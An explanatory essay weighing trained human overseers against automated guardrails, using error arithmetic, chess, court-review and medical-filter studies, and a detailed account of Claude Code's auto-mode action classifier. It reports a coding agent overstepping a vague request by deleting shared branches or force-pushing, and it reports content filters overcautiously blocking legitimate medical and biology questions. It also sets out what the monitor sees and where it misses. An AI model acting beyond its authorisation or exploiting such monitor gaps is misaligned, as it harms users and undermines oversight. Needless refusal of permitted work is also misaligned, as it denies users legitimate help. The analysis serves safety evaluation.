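# Do trained people working with AI make it more reliable than automated guardrails do?

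## What is being compared, and how to measure it

There are two broad ways to keep an AI system's mistakes from doing harm. One is to train its users to notice when it is wrong and give them the final say. The other is to add automated checks, or guardrails, that block or flag bad output before it takes effect. Many organisations do both. Working out which improves reliability more is hard without some definitions and a little arithmetic.

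A software incident shows where trained people and automated guardrails would each act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to "clean up old branches". (A branch is a parallel version of a codebase, kept either on the user's own machine or on a server shared with colleagues.) The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches. The agent took a vague request too far, and no attacker was involved.

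Either a person or an automated check can stop that command. Claude Code can ask the user for approval, and a user who reads the command carefully can refuse it. Alternatively, a separate model can read the command before it runs and block it because the user never authorised anything so drastic. Similarly, if a chatbot in a clinic suggests the wrong dose, the doctor may notice, or software that compares the dose with a reference table may stop the prescription.

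### The terms

A *guardrail* is an automated check, separate from the AI's own answer, that blocks, flags or sends back an input, output or action. Many engineers think mainly of text. For example, *guardscope* (2026), a study of controls on AI agents, describes guardrails as tools that screen a model's inputs and outputs against content and safety policies, and *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes external safeguards as filters wrapped around the model. The definition here includes actions because it would otherwise leave out the deleted branches.

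A *human-AI team* is any arrangement in which a person and an AI both contribute to a decision or piece of work. An older name, from chess, is "centaur". A *trained user* is someone who has had instruction or practice in judging when an AI is wrong, beyond ordinary use of it. The 44 physicians in a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* qualify because they had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. A year of ordinary chatbot use would not be enough. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not specify how those people are to keep that competence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also argues that organisations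 have to designate overseers and train them.

*Reliability* has several meanings in the literature. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intended. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Both describe the AI by itself. Comparing people with guardrails requires measuring the AI and its checks together, so reliability here means the share of cases in which the AI and any check on it end with a correct and harmless result. By this measure, a mediocre model with a good checker can score higher than a good model with a poor one.

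*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses *augmentation* for cases where a person with AI does better than the person alone, and *synergy* for cases where the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In one experiment the paper discusses, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with help, which is synergy. The average result across the studies the paper pooled was augmentation without synergy, as it was in the same researchers' 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*.

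Even synergy does not fully settle whether trained people improve reliability more than guardrails do, because a trained team has to outperform the AI with a guardrail, not just the AI alone. The hotel-review team did worse than even the AI without a guardrail.

### Mistakes and misuse

Bengio and colleagues distinguish malfunctions, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, from malicious use, in which someone uses a system to cause harm on purpose. The user who wanted tidy branches meant well, so the branch deletion was a malfunction. A guardrail can work against both problems, since it can stop the branch deletion and can also refuse to help someone make a poison. Training users works only against malfunctions, because someone who wants to make a poison is looking for a dangerous, accurate answer and won't check the AI's output to prevent one.

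Counting blocked misuse in the score favors guardrails, because trained users were never able to block it. A fair comparison therefore has to count only errors that reach well-meaning users.

Prompt injection is hard to classify as either misuse or error. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or a file, and an agent that reads them acts against its user's wishes. The attacker is malicious, but the user is not and has good reason to want the action stopped. To a checker, it looks like any other error. Anthropic similarly lists overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, injected instructions and a model with goals of its own as different causes of dangerous actions that all call for blocking the action.

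### The arithmetic of checking

We can describe any checker, human or automated, with two numbers. The *catch rate*, d, is the share of the AI's errors that the checker detects, and the share it misses is the miss rate. The *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the checker wrongly rejects. We can then calculate the error that remains after checking from these two rates and the AI's own accuracy, a.

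Start with the wrong answers, which make up a share 1 − a of the total. The checker misses a fraction 1 − d of them, so (1 − a)(1 − d) get through. Then take the right answers, a share a of the total, of which the checker rejects a fraction f. Suppose for the moment that somebody fixes every caught error, and that every rejected correct answer turns into an error. Then:

remaining error = (1 − a)(1 − d) + a × f

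Without any checker the error would be 1 − a. So the checker helps only if

d × (1 − a) > a × f

which is to say, only if it removes more errors than it creates.

A checker that catches half of all errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers (f = 0.02) can lower or raise the error rate, depending on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 100 errors. The checker catches 50 of them and wrongly rejects 18 of the 900 correct answers. Counting those rejections as errors, 68 remain, so the error rate falls from 10% to 6.8%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same checker catches 5 of the 10 errors but wrongly rejects about 20 of the 990 correct answers, so the error rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%.

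| AI accuracy | Errors per 1,000 before checking | Missed | Spoiled by false alarms | Errors after checking | Highest f at which this catch rate still helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 | 0.05% |

The more accurate the AI, the fewer false alarms a checker can raise and still do more good than harm. This checker starts to do net harm once the AI's accuracy, a, passes d/(d + f), or about 96%. Catching more errors would raise that threshold only a little. A checker that caught *every* error but still rejected 2% of right answers would do net harm once the AI's accuracy passed 98%.

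Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious computer commands, gives a standard example in which a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. If 10,000 people take the test, about 100 healthy people test positive, but only one person has the disease. Similarly, when the AI is 99% accurate, about 20 of every 25 answers the checker rejects are correct.

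Real models have shown the effect. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derived the same relation for language models that review their own answers. The checker there is the model itself, not a guardrail or a person, but the same arithmetic applies. On school mathematics problems, the small model Llama3-8B-Instruct went from 71.0% to 78.1% correct after reviewing its work, while the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Both models are long out of date. GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy even though it had the lower false alarm rate, spoiling 3.2% of its right answers against Llama's 8.3%, because it had few wrong answers to repair. It also repaired a smaller share of them, 23.9% against 44.9%, but even at Llama's repair rate it would have lost a little accuracy. *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, shows a similar pattern within one test.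 Self-review by five models worsened 342 answers and improved 233, and it reduced accuracy most on the easy questions, where the first answer was most often right.

### Why a catch rate is not enough

A checker that rejects everything catches every error, so we can learn very little from a catch rate alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, explains its terms with a 99% catch rate and a 58% false alarm rate. With those rates and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives an error of 52% after checking. Tests of people have the same problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test which scores only caught errors "rewards suspicion", and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors.

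One might hope to cut the false alarms and keep the catches. Usually a checker cannot do that just by becoming more lenient. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people overseeing AI, separates how well a checker can tell good from bad (its sensitivity) from how readily it raises an alarm (its threshold). The standard measure of sensitivity is

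d′ = z(d) − z(f)

where z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone can move the threshold up or down while d′ stays where it is. In a numerical model by Gan and Gan, for instance, letting the false alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% lifts the catch rate from 21.5% to 50.6% without anybody becoming more skilled.

The respectable checker from the worked example has a d′ of about 2.05. If it checks the 99%-accurate AI at that sensitivity, the threshold that leaves the fewest errors rejects about 1 correct answer in 1,800 and catches only 11% of errors. This lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.94%, which is six fewer errors in every 10,000 answers. Doing much better requires a more sensitive checker, whether that means training a person or building a better classifier.

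### Where the formula needs changing

The formula assumes that every false alarm turns a right answer into a wrong one. This is often too pessimistic for guardrails. When Claude Code's automated check blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for another route, so a false alarm, in Anthropic's words, "costs a single retry". Multiplying the second term by k, the share of false alarms that end in a wrong result, accounts for this. If k is 0.1, the checker that made the 99%-accurate AI worse instead lowers its error rate from 1% to 0.7%. The original formula fits better when a person overrules the AI and substitutes a wrong answer. A human checker can therefore do more damage than an automated one with the same false alarm rate, depending on what each does after a false alarm.

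Delay can also cause harm. A patient is worse off if a guardrail blocks a correct warning about a drug. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that even a guardrail that stopped every unsafe output could create risk through what it wrongly excludes. It also proves that for some policies no algorithm can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one, so better engineering cannot always eliminate both kinds of mistake. The proof does not show how often such mistakes happen in practice.

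The other assumption, that somebody fixes every caught error, favours the checker. It is reasonable for an unwanted deletion, because blocking the command is the only repair needed. But a doctor who senses that an AI's diagnosis is wrong still has to find the right one. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, measured this gap between detecting and correcting errors using LLaMA-2-7B, a weak older model, on school mathematics problems. A detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, and 87.6% of those flags were correct. Yet a second attempt repaired only 12.3% of wrong answers, and no policy that Hegde tried raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have led to only about 66 corrected answers.

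Hegde turns this into a rule that a flag is worth acting on only if the share of flags that are correct exceeds D/(R + D), where R is the rate at which a retry repairs a wrong answer and D is the rate at which it damages a right one. Under the original assumptions both rates are 1, so more than half of the answers a checker rejects must be wrong. The respectable checker meets this condition when the answers are 90% accurate, since 74% of those it rejects are wrong, but not when they are 99% accurate, since only 20% are.

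The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, which they aren't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0 to 10, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a live database at 7, and leaking a company's entire source code at 10. If a missed error does C times as much harm as a false alarm, the checker reduces total harm when C × d × (1 − a) exceeds a × f. For the 99%-accurate AI, that happens once C passes about 4, so a checker can reduce harm even if it increases the number of mistakes.

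Weighting errors by their average harm can also hide the worst cases, because they are rare. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine on average. A catch rate can hide catastrophic failures too. A checker that stops every overwrite of a scratch file but misses every database deletion could still catch half of all errors.

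## The case for trained people working with AI

A checker has to tell right answers from wrong ones to do much good, and raising alarms readily isn't enough. People who favour training users believe that someone who works closely with an AI can learn to tell the difference. The best-known example comes from chess, where teams of people and computers once beat the strongest computers playing alone.

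### Centaur chess

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where each had a PC running chess software beside him. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explains that the software guarded both men against tactical blunders, which cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

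In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any mix of people and machines. Grandmasters with computers beat computers playing alone, including Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. But two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they were rated 1685 and 1398, around 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they competed against. They ran four chess programs on three computers and won the final 2½–1½ against a young grandmaster who had his own computers and a colleague rated above 2600.

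Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. He credits the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into the right positions. If he is right, working with the machine is a separate skill from playing chess, and people might be able to learn it. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one tournament with a one-point margin in the final, and nobody tested his explanation by experiment.

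Engines then kept improving, and players came to depend on them in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and the rules allow engines. In The Washington Times (2016), its newly crowned world champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, admitted that nobody could achieve a significant result without engines and databases. People still contributed to research into openings, which ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes as a collaboration between player and engine.

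*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives a good example of what a person could add. In one position, the engines of the time favoured castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that White could not win because Black could blockade the dark squares. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which White wins. A hard-working person could see that the engines had misjudged the position.

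Engines based on neural networks have since closed most of that gap. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Ten players shared the title in the next final, which ended in August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and only ten wins, all because one competitor had died.

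No engine played alone in that final, so we can't tell how one would have scored. The result does suggest that human skill no longer separates the players when everyone has an engine this good. The centaur's advantage lasted while engines still made mistakes that people could spot. It may also be unusually hard for a person to add anything in chess, which Kasparov calls a "100 percent information game" because both sides can see the whole board. A doctor, by contrast, may know something about a patient that nobody has told the AI.

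### The four premises

Carrying the lesson from chess to hospitals, courts and offices takes four premises:

1. People and AI make different errors.
2. When they differ, the person can tell which of them to believe.
3. Training improves that ability.
4. The ability lasts.

If people and AI made the same errors, a person checking the AI's work would find nothing new. If people couldn't tell which answer to believe, they would change right answers to wrong ones about as often as they corrected wrong ones. If training didn't improve this skill, an organisation could only look for people who already had it. Training would also be a poor investment if the skill faded after a year of relying on AI or stopped working when the AI changed.

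Researchers have since tested each premise separately, including in trials of training, so the case doesn't have to rest on chess.

### Two chances to catch an error

Safety engineers expect every layer of protection to fail sometimes, so they combine layers that fail in different ways. The same reasoning supports pairing people with AI if the two make different errors. Radpour (2026) makes this argument in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, in reply to researchers who had judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because the models identified fewer than 70% of hazards. People miss hazards too, Radpour argues, and a hazard goes unnoticed only if the person and the AI both miss it. People miss hazards because they are tired, focused on something else, or used to the risk, while AI misses them for other reasons.

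In Radpour's example, the person is right 80% of the time and the AI only 60%. If their errors are independent, we can multiply their accuracies and error rates to get the share of cases in each combination:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 48% | 32% |
| **Person wrong** | 12% | 8% |

The person is wrong in 20% of cases and the AI in 40%, so both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, and Radpour puts the pair's reliability at 92%. Adding the AI removes more than half of the person's errors, even though the AI is much less reliable than the person. The gain is larger when the person is performing poorly. Radpour's tired night-shift worker, who notices only half of the hazards, reaches 85% with an AI that notices 70%.

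The calculation assumes the errors are independent. Suppose instead that some hazards are hard for everyone, and the AI misses 70% of the ones the person misses. The joint failure rate is then 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. If the AI misses all of them, the rate is 20% and the AI adds nothing. Radpour accepts this, and says the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to wrong AI output. A person who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer is therefore a better second layer than one who reads the AI's answer first.

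The 92% figure also assumes that the person chooses the right side every time they and the AI disagree, which happens in 44% of cases in the example. If the person chose by coin toss, the pair would be right only 70% of the time, which is worse than the person alone. To match their own unaided 80%, the person has to choose correctly in about 73% of disagreements.

When a person and an AI disagree about whether there is a hazard, a simple rule is to act on any warning from either. Radpour defends this rule by arguing that a false alarm causes friction, whereas a missed hazard can cause a catastrophe. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but the example omits false alarms because it counts only real hazards. If the person and the AI each raised a false alarm in 5% of safe situations, acting on every warning would raise the rate to just under 10%. The rule also doesn't help a doctor choose between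 two diagnoses.

Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This shows that clinicians did better with AI, but not how well the AI would have done alone.

### Reviewing default judgments

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a study of court work, tested the AI alone as well. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask the court for a default judgment in their favor. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 such requests a year from debt-collection cases and spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out judgment entirely.

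They then built an assistant using GPT-4.1, now an old model. It checks the case files against seven legal requirements, recommends whether to treat each as met, and quotes the passages that support each recommendation. The reviewer can click through to the original page.

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them all 80 minutes of training. They had designed the training with one of the court's attorneys, and it included practice cases. After the training, they randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each.

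| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
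| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| Average | 88% | 94% | 93% |

With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. They also did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that this difference was statistically significant. The study is good evidence of augmentation but only suggestive of synergy. It didn't test an AI with a guardrail.

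The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but their error rate was only slightly lower than the AI's, at about 6.3% against 7.3%. They must also have got some answers wrong where the AI was right, because otherwise their error rate would have been less than half of the AI's. If they caught exactly half of its errors, the published accuracies imply that they got roughly 3% of its correct answers wrong, and if they caught more, that rate was higher. Some of these wrong answers may be requirements that a student ran out of time to check, which the software recorded as satisfied. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, reviewers who performed like this would raise the error rate to about 3%.

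The assistant's design probably helped. The largest gains came on requirements that make a reviewer search many pages for one fact, such as the balance of the debt, where errors fell by 62%. Checking a date that the assistant has quoted is much quicker than finding it. This supports the premise that people can tell when to believe an AI, at least when it shows them evidence they can check.

The study provides less evidence about training. Both groups received training, so it can't explain the difference between them, and it covered the law and the review procedure, not how AI goes wrong. The students also had more than twice as long per case as court staff do, and they used the assistant in a single session. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, partly because reviewers might come to rely on the assistant too much or too little over weeks and months.

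### Context, surprises and responsibility

In the redundancy argument, the person is a second detector doing the same job as the AI. Supporters of human oversight also point to contributions that perhaps only a person can make.

A person often knows more about the situation than software does. The user who asked Claude Code to clean up old branches knew which branches they meant, while any software had to infer this from the request. This advantage shrinks as organisations give AI systems more of the background that their staff have. People can also adapt quickly when the standard changes. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay. Staff could apply it as soon as they heard about it, but the assistant couldn't until somebody rewrote its instructions. Worledge and colleagues worry about such "technological lock-in", in which software makes an institution's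 current practice harder to change.

A person may also notice an error that nobody foresaw. The designers of a simple guardrail decide in advance what it will check, so a dose checker won't detect that the prescription is for the wrong patient. This argument is weaker when the guardrail is itself a language model, which can evaluate cases its designers never listed. We also can't assume that trained people will notice the unexpected. Radpour, who wants people and AI to work together, cites research in which experts doing routine diagnostic work consistently missed conspicuous anomalies.

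Trained people can also be held accountable. Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant so that staff attorneys and judges make the final decision. Someone who loses part of their wages to a mistaken judgment can hold a judge responsible, but not a language model. This is a reason to keep a person in charge even if that person doesn't reduce the error rate. Accountability improves reliability only if it makes people check more carefully, and a person who is responsible for errors may still approve everything.

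### The EU AI Act

European law adopts much of this position. Two articles of the European Union's AI Act matter most. In July 2026, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed how or when each applies.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers AI literacy at companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them (deployers). The original text, the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required them from 2 February 2025 to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others operating AI for them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) softened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According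 to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the new wording as a pragmatic adjustment and stresses that the duty is still mandatory.

Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus did not change the article's wording. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. These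 requirements closely match the premise that a person can tell when to believe the AI. But the article does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch, and people who are aware of automation bias can still be subject to it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Deployers' duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority starts on the same dates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the most consequential of the changes. As of December 2026, organisations must support their staff's AI literacy but don't yet have to meet the Act's requirements for overseeing high-risk systems.

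The Act relies on technical measures as well as people. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and mentions technical backups as one way to achieve this. The Omnibus bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and its preamble lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the safeguards providers could use to prevent such misuse.

Article 14 also applies the redundancy argument to people when AI is used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The rule protects against one reviewer's inattention, but much less against a false match that convinces both.

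## The case for automated guardrails

Requiring a second person to confirm every decision, as the AI Act does for face recognition, doubles the labour, and both people may be tired at the same time. An automated check can examine every output at little extra cost. People who favour guardrails add that engineers can measure a check's error rates and fix a fault once for everyone who uses it. How much this helps depends on how many errors the check misses and how much good work it blocks, and both rates vary widely between guardrails.

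### What guardrails check

An input guardrail checks what goes into the model, such as the user's question or material an agent picks up while it works. Claude Code, for example, scans for hidden instructions in the files and web pages its agent reads, and adds a warning to anything suspicious. An output guardrail checks the model's answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. A factuality guardrail compares claims in the answer with outside evidence, for instance by looking up each reference in a library database. An action guardrail checks what an agent is about to do, such as running a command or sending a file.

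### An action guardrail, step by step

Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic suspected that many users had stopped reading them. In March 2026 Anthropic described "auto mode", which replaces user approval with a classifier, a model that decides which actions to allow and which to block.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, always run. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because version control keeps earlier versions that the user can restore. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project. Auto mode ignores the blanket permission some users had given Claude Code to run commands,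 because it would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages, both of which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, and it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer decides. Reasoning takes time and money, so auto mode uses it only for the few actions that the first stage flags.

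More than twenty rules describe what the classifier should block, such as irreversible deletions, switching off logs, and skipping safety checks on shared systems. The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. It is told to treat anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and not to take a question like "can we fix this?" as permission.

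The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of anything it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent might write a persuasive excuse for a bad action, for example that the user had implicitly approved it. It leaves out files and web pages so that any instructions hidden in them don't reach the classifier. Without this information, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. When Anthropic tried adding the explanations and file contents, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the commands gave the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

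A blocked agent can look for a safer approach, but its instructions forbid bypassing the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user how to proceed. If no user is present, it ends the session.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

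| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false alarms but can't reduce misses and may add some. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and let through fewer than one dangerous one. Both stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and let through between one and two dangerous ones, about one more than the first stage alone.

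The reasoning stage makes the system better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, as well as relaxing the standard. The sensitivity measure d′ rises from about 2.9 with the first stage alone to about 3.6 with both. If every false alarm did as much damage as a miss, the first stage alone would help only where more than 8% of actions were dangerous, while both stages together would help above 0.5%. Because a false alarm usually leads only to a retry, the real break-even point is lower still.

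The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4%. It is based on about 9 misses out of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 17% may also be too low because of how Anthropic gathered the cases. All 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases when tuning the first stage.

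In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier treated the request as consent, although the user never mentioned force-pushing. Anthropic reworded the instructions to correct this, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

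### Filters for harmful content

Content filters are mostly meant to stop misuse, which is outside this comparison, but it still counts against them when they wrongly refuse well-meaning users. How often that happens depends heavily on how narrow the filter is.

Anthropic's filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flags very few queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a linear probe, a very small statistical model, reads the AI's internal activity as it writes. The probe passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real Claude traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. Some of those queries may have deserved refusal,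 so at most 1 in 2,000 queries was wrongly flagged.

Broader filters block far more harmless content. *PGuard* (2026) introduces a family of general-purpose filters and reports that they stopped 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless queries in real text traffic, and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless responses. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guardrail models and finds that they differ widely in how they balance catching harmful content against allowing safe content, with some blocking large amounts of safe content.

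Medicine is especially hard for these filters, because doctors have good reasons to ask about lethal doses. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, ran four guardrails on 1,100 dangerous medical queries and 1,000 ordinary questions taken from a bank of medical licensing exam questions:

| Guardrail | Dangerous queries blocked, of 1,100 | Ordinary questions blocked, of 1,000 |
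|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 1,085 | 74 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B | 1,063 | 38 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 1,044 | 53 |
| OpenAI-omni-moderation | 506 | 2 |

Llama Guard catches nearly 99% of dangerous queries, but such queries are rare. If 1 clinical question in 1,000 were dangerous, it would block about 75 legitimate questions for each dangerous one. For example, it wrongly blocked a question about which drugs control breathing distress in dying patients.

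A block can also replace a good answer with a useless one. Without a guardrail, the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the dangerous queries. It usually declined and pointed the user towards proper care, and it scored 96 out of 100 for safe helpfulness. Putting Llama Guard in front of it cut unsafe answers to 0.1%, but also lowered the safe helpfulness score to about 1.

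When a guardrail blocks a question, sending it to another model does less damage than refusing to answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and had the less capable Opus 5 answer them instead. As a result, people who asked Fable 5 to explain their lab results often got the weaker model for no good reason. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests.

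A filter with a low overall false alarm rate may still refuse some people quite often. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, notes that safety classifiers are often too quick to flag content related to marginalised groups.

### Detectors of invented citations

Language models sometimes cite publications that don't exist. Automated detectors often do badly at catching these citations, even though the task seems ideal for automation because a publication is either in a database or it isn't.

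Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems ranging from wrong identifiers to publications that nobody could find.

| Tool | Bad references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
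| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalRef flagged 75% of sound references and 73% of bad ones, which is no better than guessing. Many of the mistakes came from misread PDF files or gaps in the databases. Badalova and Mayr recommend using these tools for a first screening and having a person check whatever they flag.

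CiteTracer, a newer tool, is much better at catching fabrications. It searches several sources for each reference and sends doubtful cases to specialised AI judges (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026, *Source or It Didn't Happen*). It caught 97.1% of 957 invented citations from real conference submissions, and classified 97.1% of 2,450 artificial test cases correctly. The 957 were all fabrications, so that test doesn't measure how often the tool would flag a sound reference in an ordinary paper.

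False alarms matter a great deal because invented references are still rare in most papers. In January 2026 the information systems researcher H. Kemal İlter published an automated audit of 50 survey papers on AI, which reported that 17% of their citations could not be traced. He withdrew that figure in November. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first audit had classified 939 citations as phantoms, but none matched a fabricated reference. Its software had garbled identifiers and had read no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained 9 of the 13 fabrications. If RefChecker performed on those 9,012 references as it did in Badalova and Mayr's test, it would catch nearly all of the 13, but only about 1 in 360 of its flags would be correct.

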